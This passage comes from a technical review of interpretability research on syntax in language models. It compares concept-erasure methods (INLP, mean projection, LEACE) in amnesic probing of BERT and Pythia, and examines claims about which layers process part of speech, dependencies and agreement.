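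They also report that probe accuracy and importance are uncorrelated across the six properties, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.085 (printed as "8.5", presumably a percentage; p = 0.871). This is weak evidence, because with only six properties a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. Named entities also rank as the easiest property to decode, although the probe beats always guessing the most common label by only 7 points. Ranking the properties by the probe's gain over that baseline instead gives a correlation of 0.77 with the drop in word prediction. The phrase boundary results show that a property can be easy to decode from a layer and yet make no visible difference when INLP removes it there, but the table doesn't show that probe scores are unrelated to use in general.

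Reproducing a visible word is also an odd test of grammar, and BERT was trained mainly on masked words, so Elazar and colleagues repeated the experiment with each target word masked. Accuracy before removal was 56.98%. Removing coarse part-of-speech information lowered it to 33.28%, while random removal lowered it to 54.55%. Phrase boundaries now made a small difference. Removing phrase ends lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for random removal.

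The specific errors are more convincing evidence than the overall accuracy. With coarse part of speech removed, accuracy on masked determiners such as "the" fell from 82.29% to 16.64%, and on conjunctions from 78.01% to 4.28%. On nouns it fell only from 42.91% to 34.26%. Random removal left accuracy on determiners at 83.53%. In the examples that Elazar and colleagues inspected, BERT predicted "rotate", "say" and "final" in place of "and", "of" and "a". They also ran an automatic tagger on BERT's predictions for 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks. The number of predictions tagged as nouns or verbs rose from 200 before the removal to 3,982 after it. A model that has lost part-of-speech information should make this kind of mistake, whereas there is no particular reason to expect general damage to turn function words into nouns and verbs.

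### When almost nothing is left

The largest drop in the table, for dependency relations, is the hardest to interpret. To erase these relations, INLP removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT-base's vectors. Removing 738 random directions lowered word-prediction accuracy to 12.31%, so most of the fall to 7.05% would have happened whichever directions were removed. Restoring the dependency labels brought accuracy back to only 73.78%, and Elazar and colleagues accept that they must have removed other features as well.

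With masked words, INLP removed 820 directions, which is more than the space has dimensions, so they can't all have been independent. Accuracy was 4.67% after both INLP and random removal. By the study's own criterion, this comparison gives no evidence that BERT uses dependency relations.

Accuracy is 4.67% both after INLP and after the removal of 820 random directions. The random directions almost certainly span all 768 dimensions, so removing them turns every vector into zeros. The output layer then gives the same answer for every word, and 4.67% is probably just the share of words for which that answer is right. INLP's identical score suggests that it removed everything too, so the result isn't evidence for or against the model's use of the property.

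### Mean projection

INLP needs so many rounds partly because its probe is usually a support vector machine, which places the boundary between two classes where the gap between them is widest. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, point out that this boundary depends mainly on the outermost points of each class. Projecting along its direction can leave the bulk of the two classes in different places, so the next probe can still separate them.

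Their alternative, mean projection, uses all the points. If μ₊ and μ₋ are the average vectors of the two classes, it removes the single direction

w = μ₊ − μ₋

Mean projection gives both classes of a binary property the same average. A property with n labels needs n − 1 projections. On static word vectors labelled as masculine, feminine or neutral, a linear probe scored 34.1% after mean projection and 34.9% after INLP, where chance is about 33%. INLP typically needed 10 to 15 rounds to erase gender.

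INLP's vectors matched human judgements of word similarity better than those from mean projection (a correlation of 0.489, against 0.373), but Haghighatkhah and colleagues got the same improvement by adding random projections after mean projection. INLP's extra rounds had evidently been changing the vectors in ways unrelated to gender. This is a serious flaw for amnesic probing, which depends on removing the chosen property and leaving everything else in place.

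A few extreme points can pull a class average away from the rest of the class, and the projection would then remove the wrong direction. Haghighatkhah and colleagues also propose a version that uses a kind of median and has a theoretical guarantee, but it takes too long to compute for vectors with hundreds of dimensions.

### LEACE

A method defeats linear probes when none of them can achieve a lower average loss than a constant prediction. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that this happens if, and only if, every class has the same average vector. Equal averages are enough when the loss is convex, as is the cross-entropy used to train most probes. A linear probe's average loss then can't be lower than it would be if each vector were replaced by the average of its class. If the class averages are all equal, the probe would receive the same input every time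 after this replacement and could only give a constant prediction.

Mean projection already satisfies this condition. But many other transformations do too, and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the vectors least, as measured by the average squared distance between old and new. Its formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

where μ is the average of all the vectors. The matrix W rescales the data so that it varies equally in all directions and its coordinates are uncorrelated. P then picks out the part of the rescaled vector that is correlated with the labels, and W⁺ converts that part back to the original scale. Subtracting it from x removes the property in one step, without training any probe.

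For a property with two labels, the formula becomes simpler. Let s be the difference between the class averages and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. If the data is centred on zero and Σ has an inverse, then

mean projection: x′ = x − s (sᵀx) / (sᵀs)

LEACE: x′ = x − s (sᵀΣ⁻¹x) / (sᵀΣ⁻¹s)

Both methods shift the vector along s, but LEACE uses the correlations between coordinates to decide how far. Belrose and colleagues give an example in which the points (1, 2) and (−1, 0) belong to class +1, and the points (1, 0) and (−1, −2) belong to class −1. The class averages are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so they differ only in the second coordinate.

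| Class | Original | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| +1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| −1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| −1 | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

Mean projection and LEACE both give the two classes identical sets of points. Mean projection sets the second coordinate to zero, with an average squared change of 2. LEACE replaces the second coordinate with the best guess from the first, which contains no information about the class, and its average squared change is only 1.

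The guarantee covers only convex losses, and accuracy is not one, so a linear classifier may still detect the property. Suppose that three examples of one class have the scores 0, 0 and 0, and three of another class have 1, 1 and −2. Both classes average zero, so logistic regression would learn nothing. But the rule "second class if the score is above 0.5" is right five times out of six. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about AUROC, which measures how often a score ranks a member of one class above a member of the other. Here the AUROC is 0.67, while chance level is 0.5.

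LEACE has a large practical advantage over INLP. When Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT-base with 18 coarse tags, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, and a probe could still predict tags more accurately than always guessing the most common one.

### The BERT experiment repeated

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, ran the full procedure with all three methods on dependency relations and the two sets of part-of-speech tags. The table gives word-prediction accuracy in percent without masking. Each random column gives the accuracy after removing as many random directions as the method beside it removes.

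| Method | Dependency relation | Random | 45 tags | Random | 12 tags | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 94.12 | – | 94.12 | – | 94.12 | – |
| INLP | 8.74 | 4.67 | 14.60 | 4.86 | 72.95 | 90.21 |
| Mean projection | 79.49 | 93.98 | 65.39 | 93.85 | 86.87 | 94.05 |
| LEACE | 86.82 | 93.71 | 70.96 | 94.01 | 90.18 | 93.95 |

For two of the three properties, removing random directions did more damage than INLP. This never happened with mean projection or LEACE. The original study found a clear effect for the 45 tags, with 12.31% after INLP and 56.47% after random removal. In the new run, INLP needed 765 directions instead of 585, and the effect disappeared. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the difference largely to random factors in INLP, such as the starting weights of its probes.

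The random control also removed more dimensions than INLP did. INLP's directions overlap, so removing 779 of them for dependency relations only reduced the number of dimensions in the test data from 739 to 110. A random set of 779 directions hardly overlaps, so removing it leaves nothing. The figure of 4.67% matches the one the original study found after removing 820 directions, as expected if both cases leave only zeros. INLP's failure here therefore shows that counting directions is a poor way to match the two conditions when the count approaches the size of the space, not that INLP's directions were unimportant.

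The newer methods show much smaller effects. Removing dependency relations lowered BERT's accuracy by 87 points in the original study, but by only 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE. Most of the original drop must therefore have come from collateral damage. The smaller effects are better evidence that BERT uses the information, because random removal now lowers accuracy by less than half a point. For masked words, removing dependency relations with LEACE reduced accuracy from 56.98% to 48.20%, while random removal reduced it to 56.54%. This indicates that BERT uses dependency relations in the masked case, where the INLP results were inconclusive.

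Restoring the labels also worked better with mean projection and LEACE, which brought accuracy for dependency relations back to about 97%, compared with 87% for INLP. The breakdown by word class partly agrees with the one in the original study. Removing part of speech still hurt determiners badly under every method. It affected particles, such as the "to" in "to leave", only under INLP, so their large drop in the original study may have been another side effect of INLP. But the accuracy on conjunctions moves in steps of 20 points, which suggests that the test included very few of them.

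The random control has become almost too easy to pass, because removing 12 random directions out of 768 barely changes a vector. The 12 directions that separate parts of speech probably account for much more of the variation between words. For the 12 tags, the average cosine similarity between a vector before and after LEACE was 0.89, compared with 0.97 for random removal. A stricter control would remove directions that change the vectors as much as LEACE does but are unrelated to grammar.

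Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report single runs on one model, and they couldn't obtain the data for named entities and phrase boundaries. They argue that testing these would add nothing, since INLP gave no clear results for them. But phrase boundaries are the best example of a property that can be decoded from BERT's last layer but isn't used there, and a finding of no effect needs a precise method as much as a positive finding does. INLP remains popular, and Dobrzeniecka and colleagues counted 125 papers since 2024 that cite it without mentioning either alternative.

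### Removing part of speech from every layer

If researchers erase a property from only one layer, later layers may rebuild it from what remains. INLP is too destructive to apply at every layer, but LEACE makes it feasible to do so, in a procedure that Belrose and colleagues call concept scrubbing. They erase the property from the input to the first layer, run the cleaned vectors through that layer, fit a new eraser to the result, and repeat this for each later layer. The erasers need to be fitted in sequence because each removal changes the vectors that the next layer receives.

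Belrose and colleagues scrubbed part-of-speech information from seven LLaMA and Pythia models. They measured performance as the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text, so lower is better. For LLaMA 7B, scrubbing raised this from 0.69 to 1.73, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. An older method, which doesn't adjust for correlations between coordinates, raised it to 3.24. They conclude that language models rely heavily on part of speech, and that the older method would have exaggerated how much.

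LEACE may also exaggerate the importance of the information it removes. After scrubbing, Pythia 6.9B needed 3.57 bits per byte, whereas a model that ignores context and uses only token frequencies would need 2.66. Losing information about grammar can't by itself make predictions worse than those made without context. The scrubbed model probably also failed because its layers received vectors unlike any in training, a problem the random control doesn't reproduce.

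### Correlated features

Better projections don't solve the more basic problem that a probe may rely on something other than the property it is named after. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved that this can happen even in very favourable conditions. They assume that one group of coordinates holds the property and predicts it perfectly, while another holds the features for the main task, so the task features can't make a probe more accurate. But if those features are correlated with the property among the examples closest to the boundary, giving them some weight moves the boundary further from those examples. A probe trained to maximise that distance will therefore use them.

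Suppose that a state is (m, p), where p holds the property and m is all that the main classifier uses. It answers "yes" when m is positive. An ideal probe for the property would have the direction (0, 1), but because of the correlation it learns (0.6, 0.8). Projecting along that direction changes the first coordinate to

m′ = 0.64m − 0.48p

The state (1, 2) becomes (−0.32, 0.24), so the classifier's answer flips from "yes" to "no". The state (1, −2) becomes (1.6, −1.2), and the answer stays "yes". The classifier did not use the property before the removal, but its answers now depend on it. A researcher who saw accuracy fall would wrongly conclude that the classifier had been using the property.

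Neither of Elazar and colleagues' controls would reliably catch this. Removing random directions would probably do less damage, because they have no systematic tilt towards the task's features. Restoring the labels could seem to confirm the mistake, because if the labels reveal p, a retrained classifier can add 0.48p back to m′ and recover the correct answer every time.

Kumar and colleagues checked the prediction on three real datasets and an artificial one. In MultiNLI, for example, the task was to detect contradictions, and the property was the presence of negative words such as "nobody" and "never", which are more common in contradictions. Like Ravichander and colleagues, they trained classifiers on examples in which the property never varied, and then ran INLP. On MultiNLI, the classifier did no better than chance at every level of correlation they tried except zero. On two sets of tweets,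 its accuracy fell below 60%. Stopping early did not help. In the artificial data, where they could change the property in the text and observe the response, some classifiers depended on it more after several rounds of INLP than at the start.

Mean projection and LEACE remove fewer directions but have the same problem. If the states with and without the property average (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8), mean projection removes the same slanted direction as the faulty probe. LEACE must remove it too, because its guarantee requires that nothing correlated with the labels remain. Any method that fully erases part of speech from linear probes must also erase whatever predicts part of speech, such as word frequency or position in the sentence. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes SPLINCE, a successor to LEACE that preserves the relationship between the vectors and the task's labels. This could help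 when the task is to detect contradictions, but it is less promising for word prediction. A word largely determines its own part of speech, so preserving the vectors' relationship to the words conflicts with erasing part of speech.

A drop after removal is therefore evidence about a group of correlated features that includes the property. To narrow this down, researchers need evidence such as the switch from function words to nouns and verbs, which part of speech explains better than most of its correlated features do.

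### What linear removal leaves behind

The opposite error is to conclude that a model ignores a property because removal had no effect. INLP, mean projection and LEACE erase only what a linear probe can find. When Ravfogel and colleagues removed gender from static word vectors with 35 rounds of INLP, a linear probe's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but an MLP probe with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. In Haghighatkhah and colleagues' experiments, an MLP probe reached 81.6% after mean projection.

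A network's later layers are non-linear, so they may be able to use what remains. Even a linear output layer can. Recall the state with two coordinates, each 1 or −1, that represents a plural when they are equal. The plural states (1, 1) and (−1, −1) average (0, 0), and so do the singular ones, so LEACE finds nothing to remove. Now let the output matrix score four words with these weights:

| Word | Weights | State in which it scores highest |
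|---|---|---|
| dogs | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| cats | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| dog | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| cat | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) |

The model chooses a plural noun in exactly the plural states, although no linear probe trained in the usual way could predict number from them. This is possible because choosing the highest of several linear scores is not a linear operation. Similarly, Belrose and colleagues acknowledge that a second classifier can sometimes recover an erased property from the first one's output probabilities. The result for phrase starts is therefore compatible with BERT using them in a form that INLP didn't remove.

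Information erased from a dataset as a whole can also remain in subsets of it. Ravfogel and colleagues note that a set of biographies can contain no linear information about gender overall, while a probe trained only on the nurses' biographies can still predict it. Similarly, a method could erase part of speech over all words but leave it decodable among a subset, such as words that follow a comma.

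*Shielded Representations* (2023) extends INLP to non-linear probes. It trains a neural network to predict the property and then moves each vector in the direction that changes the network's score f fastest:

h′ = h − f(h)∇f / ‖∇f‖²

Here ∇f is the gradient, the direction of steepest increase at h. If f is linear, the method is ordinary projection. If f is non-linear, each vector moves in its own direction, so the method doesn't have to remove the same direction from every vector. But the method defeats only one network, and another may still find the property. Belrose and colleagues report that earlier non-linear erasers, built for one family of functions, didn't work well against others. They conjecture that no practical method can hide a property from every non-linear probe without badly damaging the vectors, unless researchers know in detail how the data were generated.

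Researchers who want to know whether a model uses a property may do better to change the property's value than to remove it. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) scores methods on how completely they transform the chosen property and how little they disturb others. It finds that improving one score tends to worsen the other, and that no method does well at every layer. Removal was far less reliable than counterfactual intervention, which replaces one value with another, such as singular with plural. One possible reason is that a network regularly processes singular and plural states but may never have processed a state with no grammatical number. The more reliable methods also changed the models' behaviour more, so when removing a property has little effect, the removal may have been incomplete, or the model may not use the property.

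## Claims about which layers hold syntax

Most of the removal experiments acted on a network's last layer, but researchers have also wanted to know what the earlier layers do. Older language software worked as a pipeline that tagged parts of speech, used the tags to parse the sentence, and used the parse to work out who did what to whom. A widely repeated claim is that BERT learned the same sequence by itself, with each step in its own region of the network. Researchers first made this kind of claim about recurrent networks.

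### Depth in the network and depth in the tree

*Deep RNNs Encode Soft Hierarchical Syntax* (Blevins, Levy and Zettlemoyer, 2018) compared the layers of four recurrent networks, each trained on a different task: dependency parsing, semantic role labelling, English-to-German translation or language modelling. For each word, an MLP probe predicted the part of speech and the types of the phrases one, two and three levels above it in the parse tree. For "garden" in "The dog slept in the garden", the correct answers are noun, noun phrase ("the garden"), prepositional phrase ("in the garden") and verb phrase ("slept in the garden").

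The table gives the probe's accuracy in percent for two of the networks. The baseline assigns each word its most frequent label, and layer 0 is the network's input.

| Network | Label | Baseline | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic roles | Part of speech | 88.0 | 87.3 | 90.6 | 86.9 | 78.3 | 53.9 |
| Semantic roles | One level up | 81.9 | 79.8 | 87.3 | 88.9 | 88.4 | 78.7 |
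| Semantic roles | Two levels up | 54.2 | 50.4 | 68.1 | 73.9 | 75.5 | 63.3 |
| Semantic roles | Three levels up | 45.1 | 44.1 | 54.2 | 61.6 | 64.5 | 54.9 |
| Translation | Part of speech | 88.0 | 86.2 | 92.7 | 92.0 | 91.9 | 92.0 |
| Translation | One level up | 81.9 | 80.2 | 89.8 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 90.8 |
| Translation | Two levels up | 54.2 | 53.7 | 70.7 | 73.1 | 75.7 | 77.8 |
| Translation | Three levels up | 45.1 | 43.6 | 56.3 | 59.1 | 63.0 | 67.5 |

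In both networks, the probe's accuracy tends to peak in later layers for labels from higher in the tree. Blevins and colleagues suggest that each layer builds on the simpler syntax of the layer before it. At layer 4 of the network for semantic roles, the probe does far worse on parts of speech than the baseline, so the network seems by then to have replaced syntax with information for its own task.

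The language model, the only one of the four trained on plain text without labels or translations, fits this account least well. Its best layer for part of speech was layer 2, and Blevins and colleagues report that it also peaked at layer 2 on the three phrase labels. The translation network's results conflict across kinds of syntactic label. The probe's accuracy at deciding whether a dependency links two words peaked at 73% at layer 1, then fell to 63% at layer 2 and stayed there in later layers. But its accuracy on the phrase labels two and three levels up kept rising until layer 4.

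The experiment also had no untrained networks for comparison. Parts of speech were also easier to predict from the first layer in Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTMs, so the early peak for that label may be partly due to the architecture. Phrases higher in the tree are also longer. Those above "garden" contain two, three and four words, so the later peaks could reflect how many words the network has to combine instead of how abstract the label is.

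### Two ways to assign a layer to a task

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, extended the question to BERT and to tasks about meaning. They built partly on *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* (2018). By their summary, that paper found that a language model's lower layers encode local syntax and its higher layers encode more complex aspects of meaning. They applied edge probing to eight tasks, mainly with the 24-layer BERT-large, and computed two statistics for each.

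The first comes from a probe with access to every layer. The probe's input for word i is a weighted sum of that word's vectors,

hᵢ = γ Σ_ℓ s_ℓ hᵢ,ℓ

where ℓ runs from 0 (the word vectors before any context) to the last layer L. The weights s_ℓ are positive and add up to 1, and γ sets the overall scale. The probe learns all of these while it trains on the task. The centre of the mixing weights is the average layer that results:

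centre = Σ_ℓ ℓ × s_ℓ

The centre alone does not show how widely the weights are spread across layers. In BERT-large, the centre is 12 if the probe gives all its weight to layer 12, and also if it weights layers 0 to 24 equally. Tenney and colleagues therefore also report how far the weights are from uniform.

The second statistic uses a series of probes. The first has only layer 0, the next has layers 0 and 1, and so on up to the whole network. The gain from layer ℓ is

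Δ_ℓ = score with layers 0 to ℓ − score with layers 0 to ℓ − 1

and the expected layer is the average of the layer numbers, weighted by the gains:

expected layer = Σ_ℓ ℓ × Δ_ℓ / Σ_ℓ Δ_ℓ

Here ℓ starts at 1, so examples that the probe gets right from the word vectors alone don't count. Suppose that an encoder has four layers and that two tasks give these scores:

| Layers available | Task A: score | Task A: gain | Task B: score | Task B: gain |
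|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | – | 60 | – |
| 0–1 | 88 | 8 | 62 | 2 |
| 0–2 | 92 | 4 | 66 | 4 |
| 0–3 | 93 | 1 | 74 | 8 |
| 0–4 | 93 | 0 | 76 | 2 |

For task A, the expected layer is (1 × 8 + 2 × 4 + 3 × 1) / 13, or about 1.5. For task B it is 42/16, or about 2.6.

Gains can also be negative, because extra inputs can lead a probe to overfit. Tenney and colleagues found such drops in the last one or two layers of BERT. If task A's score fell to 92 at layer 4, its expected layer would fall from 1.5 to 1.25, even though the gains from the layers that help with the task would be unchanged.

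### The pipeline in BERT

Part of speech came first on both statistics, followed by phrases, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. Syntactic tasks also tended to have weights concentrated on a few layers. For two of the semantic tasks (relations between entities and the properties of participants), the weights were almost uniform and the score kept improving across nearly all layers, so the average layer does not tie these tasks to a particular part of the network.

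The two statistics agree much more on the order of the tasks than on which layers handle them. In BERT-large, the largest gains for many tasks came in layers 1 to 7, but the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to shallow cues from which a probe can predict many labels. In one of their datasets, 89% of part-of-speech tags were already correct at layer 0. The expected layer for part of speech therefore depends on the minority of words that need context.

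The statistics differ more for named entities. Many of them became predictable at layer 1, which gives the task a low expected layer, but the score kept improving into the higher layers. Finer distinctions, such as between an organisation and a place with a government, may need those layers.

Individual sentences did not always follow the average order. In a sentence that begins "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes on BERT-base at first classified "toronto" as a place. After they identified it as the thing being "smoked", the preferred label changed to an organisation, in this case a sports team. Tenney and colleagues conclude that BERT can use higher-level information to revise a lower-level decision. The probes show that the entity label changed after the semantic role was identified, but testing whether the role caused the change would require intervening on the role and checking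 whether the label still changed.

Tenney and colleagues acknowledge this kind of limitation. They write that observing a pattern "does not tell us how it is used" and recommend combining probes with studies of behaviour. However, their abstract describes regions of BERT as responsible for each step, which probe scores alone can't show.

### Different words, different layers

de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, tested whether the order holds outside English. They probed BERTje, a Dutch version of BERT, and multilingual BERT, which trained on 104 languages, with four kinds of task on Dutch text. They found roughly the same pipeline in both. But the mixing weights peaked earlier in multilingual BERT than in BERTje on every dataset, so the number of a layer means little without the model it belongs to.

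For both models, part-of-speech probes performed best, and assigned the most weight, somewhere between layers 5 and 9 of 12. The weights declined in the last layers. De Vries and colleagues suggest that BERT gives up some generalisations there because it has to turn its representations back into particular words.

They then examined the part-of-speech task more closely. They trained a separate probe on each of the 13 sets of vectors from each model. All 26 probes correctly tagged the same 85% of the test words, so the analysis used the remaining 1,720. For grammatical categories with a fixed list of members, such as determiners and pronouns, scores mostly rose over the first six layers and then stayed level. Scores for nouns rose quickly, while scores for verbs kept rising for longer. Adjectives and adverbs became harder to identify in later layers. The probes were also more likely to confuse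 nouns with adjectives in the second half of the network than in the first.

The best layer for "part of speech" therefore averages over categories with different profiles. A text with more adjectives could have a different best layer from one with more verbs, even in the same network. But de Vries and colleagues found similar mixing weights for two Dutch datasets from different genres, so ordinary differences between texts may not matter much for this task. For other tasks, the choice of examples mattered a great deal.

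### 196 orders of the same seven tasks

Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, repeated the expected-layer measurements on BERT-base for seven of the eight tasks, leaving out part of speech. They confirmed the findings but disputed the explanation. Tasks differ in more than whether they concern syntax or meaning. For example, the relevant words are farther apart in some tasks than in others.

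They defined an example's context length as the distance between the first and last tokens that the label concerns, such as the length of a named entity or the distance between the two words in a dependency. They trained each probe on all the examples, then computed the expected layer separately for test examples in different ranges of context length. For coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and relations between entities, the expected layer rose as they included examples with longer contexts.

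This can reverse the order of two tasks. Take an invented case in which dependencies have a lower expected layer than entities at both lengths:

| Task | Short contexts | Long contexts | Share of long contexts | Expected layer overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entities | 4 | 7 | 10% | 4.3 |
| Dependencies | 3 | 6 | 90% | 5.7 |

The overall averages are 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 7 = 4.3 for entities and 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.7 for dependencies. Entities now seem to come first, but only because most entities are short and most dependencies are long. If both tasks had equal numbers of short and long examples, the averages would be 5.5 for entities and 4.5 for dependencies, and dependencies would come first again.

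The calculation assumes that the layers above layer 0 raise the score by the same amount for short and long examples. Otherwise the group with the larger gain has more influence on the result, because the expected layer weights each layer by its gain. If long entities gained three times as much as short ones, the figure for entities would be 4.75 instead of 4.3, even with the same examples in the dataset.

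Slobodkin and colleagues found this reversal in BERT. Within every range of lengths, dependencies had a lower expected layer than entities. But when they compared dependencies of length 9 or more with entities of length 3 to 5, dependencies had the higher expected layer. In this case, controlling for length supports the order in Tenney and colleagues' abstract, which puts parsing before entities, and failing to control for it can hide that order.

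Slobodkin and colleagues could produce 196 different orders of the seven tasks by allowing each task its own mixture of lengths. One of these orders puts semantic roles before named entities and coreference before the properties of participants. Seven tasks have 5,040 possible orders, so about 96% of them were impossible under any mixture. Some of the 196 orders also come from very lopsided mixtures that no ordinary dataset would have.

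A stricter comparison gives both tasks the same mixture. If E₁(c) and E₂(c) are the expected layers of two tasks at context length c, and P₁(c) is the share of the first task's examples with that length, the adjusted difference is

Σ_c [E₂(c) − E₁(c)] × P₁(c)

In the invented case, with entities as the first task, this is 0.9 × (3 − 4) + 0.1 × (6 − 7) = −1, so dependencies come one layer earlier. For the real tasks, the adjustment could make the difference between two tasks more than 50 times larger (a change of 1.24 layers) or shrink it by 86% (a change of 0.73 layers). It also reversed the order of some pairs of tasks. In a 12-layer network, a gap of less than one layer is therefore weak evidence about which task comes first unless the researcher has matched the examples.

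The study does not cover part of speech, because each label concerns a single word and the task has no long examples to compare with short ones. Its place at the start of the pipeline may be due to having only short examples. Some differences between tasks also remain after matching for length, as the results for dependencies and entities show. Slobodkin and colleagues recommend using the same method to test other factors that could matter.

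The experiment supports the weaker claim that, for several tasks, BERT's later layers help most with labels that depend on words far apart. This could also explain the recurrent network results more simply, since phrases higher in the tree cover more words. The explanation concerns how information spreads through the layers and doesn't require separate stages for syntax and meaning.

### Removing a property layer by layer

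The expected layer describes where in the network a property becomes decodable, but Elazar and colleagues tested at which layers BERT's predictions depend on it. They applied INLP to the output of one layer at a time, let the remaining layers run normally, and compared the resulting word predictions with those under the same random control as before.

When BERT could see the word it had to predict, removing information about the 12 coarse part-of-speech tags reduced its prediction accuracy most at layer 11, by 40.99 percentage points. An ordinary probe could predict the tags from every layer with more than 80% accuracy, so probe scores alone would have given no reason to single out layer 11. The pipeline account would have implied that the largest drop would occur at an early layer.

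However, BERT may work out parts of speech in a layer other than layer 11. Elazar and colleagues also trained new probes on the layers after each removal. When they removed part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, the later probes scored only 6 to 13 points lower than usual. When they removed it from a higher layer, the probes scored 17 to 46 points lower. BERT can apparently rebuild most of the information if enough layers remain, either from other words or from traces that a linear probe misses. Removing it from an early layer may therefore do little harm even if BERT normally uses it there.

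Repair by later layers can't be the whole explanation, because no layers follow the last one, yet removal there did less damage than removal from layer 11. The number of directions INLP removes and its side effects can also differ between layers. LEACE did much less damage than INLP when removing the same tags from the last layer, so more precise removal might change the comparison between layers as well as the size of the effects.

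Masking the target word gave a different pattern:

| Property | Most damaging layers, word visible | Most damaging layers, word masked |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 11 | 3 and its neighbours, also 12 |
| Named entity | 11 | 4 |
| Start of a phrase | – | 5 and 7 |
| End of a phrase | – | 6 |

For masked words, part of speech mattered most around layer 3, but a probe could read it accurately only towards the end of the network. A researcher using an ordinary probe to find the important layers would therefore mostly have chosen layers too late in the network. BERT also recovered little part-of-speech information when it was removed early. After removal from layer 2, probes on the later layers scored between 32.7% and 42.1%, compared with 31.76% for always guessing the most common tag.

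When words are masked, BERT seems to rely on phrase boundaries more in its middle layers than in its last. This partly explains why removing them from the last layer had so little effect, although removing phrase starts from the middle layers also had only a small effect.

Elazar and colleagues present their findings as partly at odds with the pipeline. Part of speech does not fit it, but entities fit reasonably well, since removing entity information from visible words did the most damage at layer 11, with a loss of 31.09 points. Model size is unlikely to explain the disagreement. Elazar and colleagues used BERT-base and Tenney and colleagues' main results concern BERT-large, but Tenney and colleagues found the same general order in BERT-base, with each task at about the same relative depth.

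A better explanation is that the studies measure different things. Part of speech can become decodable at layer 1 and still be needed at layer 11, so both results could be right about BERT. But the first result doesn't justify the inference that part-of-speech processing happens early and is over by the time later layers deal with meaning.

### Middle layers in the 2026 review

In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformer language models, up to the end of July 2025. Of the 147 studies that used probes, 85% reported recovering syntactic information. Graichen and colleagues acknowledge that journals and conferences may favour positive results, but the rate is high enough that syntax is very likely to be generally decodable from these models.

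Only 56 of the studies included in that figure reported where in the network the probes worked best, and the most common location was the middle layers. The structural probe's results on BERT fit this pattern.

The agreement is broader than any single experiment but less broad than 56 independent tests would be. BERT accounts for 30% of the results in the review's database, and BERT and its variants together make up 58%. English is the only language studied in 69% of the articles. Several studies may therefore have found the same peak in the same model. Graichen and colleagues also noticed that researchers differ on where the "middle" layers end and the "upper" layers begin.

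The studies typically describe syntax as more strongly encoded in the middle layers, without claiming that it is absent elsewhere. Graichen and colleagues favour a gradual, overlapping transformation over a strict pipeline, with information accumulating and changing form from layer to layer. They cite a 2022 study by Niu and others as an example of this view. The Dutch results also fit it, since probe performance on categories such as verbs and adjectives rose and fell at different depths, with no clear boundary between stages.

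The best-supported general claim about layers is therefore that in many transformers, especially BERT and its relatives, probes extract syntax more easily from somewhere around the middle than from other layers. Graichen and colleagues also conclude that much of syntactic processing occurs there. A count of the layers with the best probe scores can't establish that, as the gap between probe scores and removal effects in BERT shows. Only 19% of the studies in the review used any method that intervenes on the model.

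### One agreement circuit, followed through training

To locate a computation, researchers now often look for a circuit, a small set of components that together produce a behaviour. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, searched for the circuit that makes Pythia models prefer "The keys to the cabinet are" to "The keys to the cabinet is". They followed it through training in the 16-layer pythia-1b and in ten versions of the 24-layer pythia-410m that started from different random weights.

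The components are neurons and attention heads. A neuron here is a single unit in a layer's feed-forward network. An attention head is one of several parts of a layer's self-attention, each of which combines information from other positions in its own way. Yao and colleagues ranked neurons by their estimated contribution to the choice of verb, then tested the candidates by changing them.

They score a set of components in two ways, based on the gap G between the log probabilities of the two verb forms. Let G_b be the average gap for the original sentences, where a positive value favours the correct verb, and G_s the gap for the same two verbs after the subject changes number. The necessity of the set is

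(G_b − gap with the components set to their average values) / G_b

and its sufficiency is

(G_b − gap with the components copied from the other sentence) / (G_b − G_s)

If the components carry all the information about number, fixing them at their averages should reduce the gap to zero. Copying them from "The keys to the cabinet" into "The key to the cabinet" should make the model favor the plural verb as strongly as it does when the subject is plural. Both measures would then be 100%.

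In the trained pythia-1b, Yao and colleagues built a circuit of only 18 neurons and one head. Setting the circuit's activations to their averages reduced the gap from 3.48 to 0.76, a necessity of 78%. Copying in the circuit's activations from the other sentence changed the gap to −2.29. Since G_s was −3.48, the sufficiency is 5.77/6.96, or 83%. On sentences with relative clauses and on natural examples from Wikipedia, necessity was at least 73% and sufficiency at least 80% in each.

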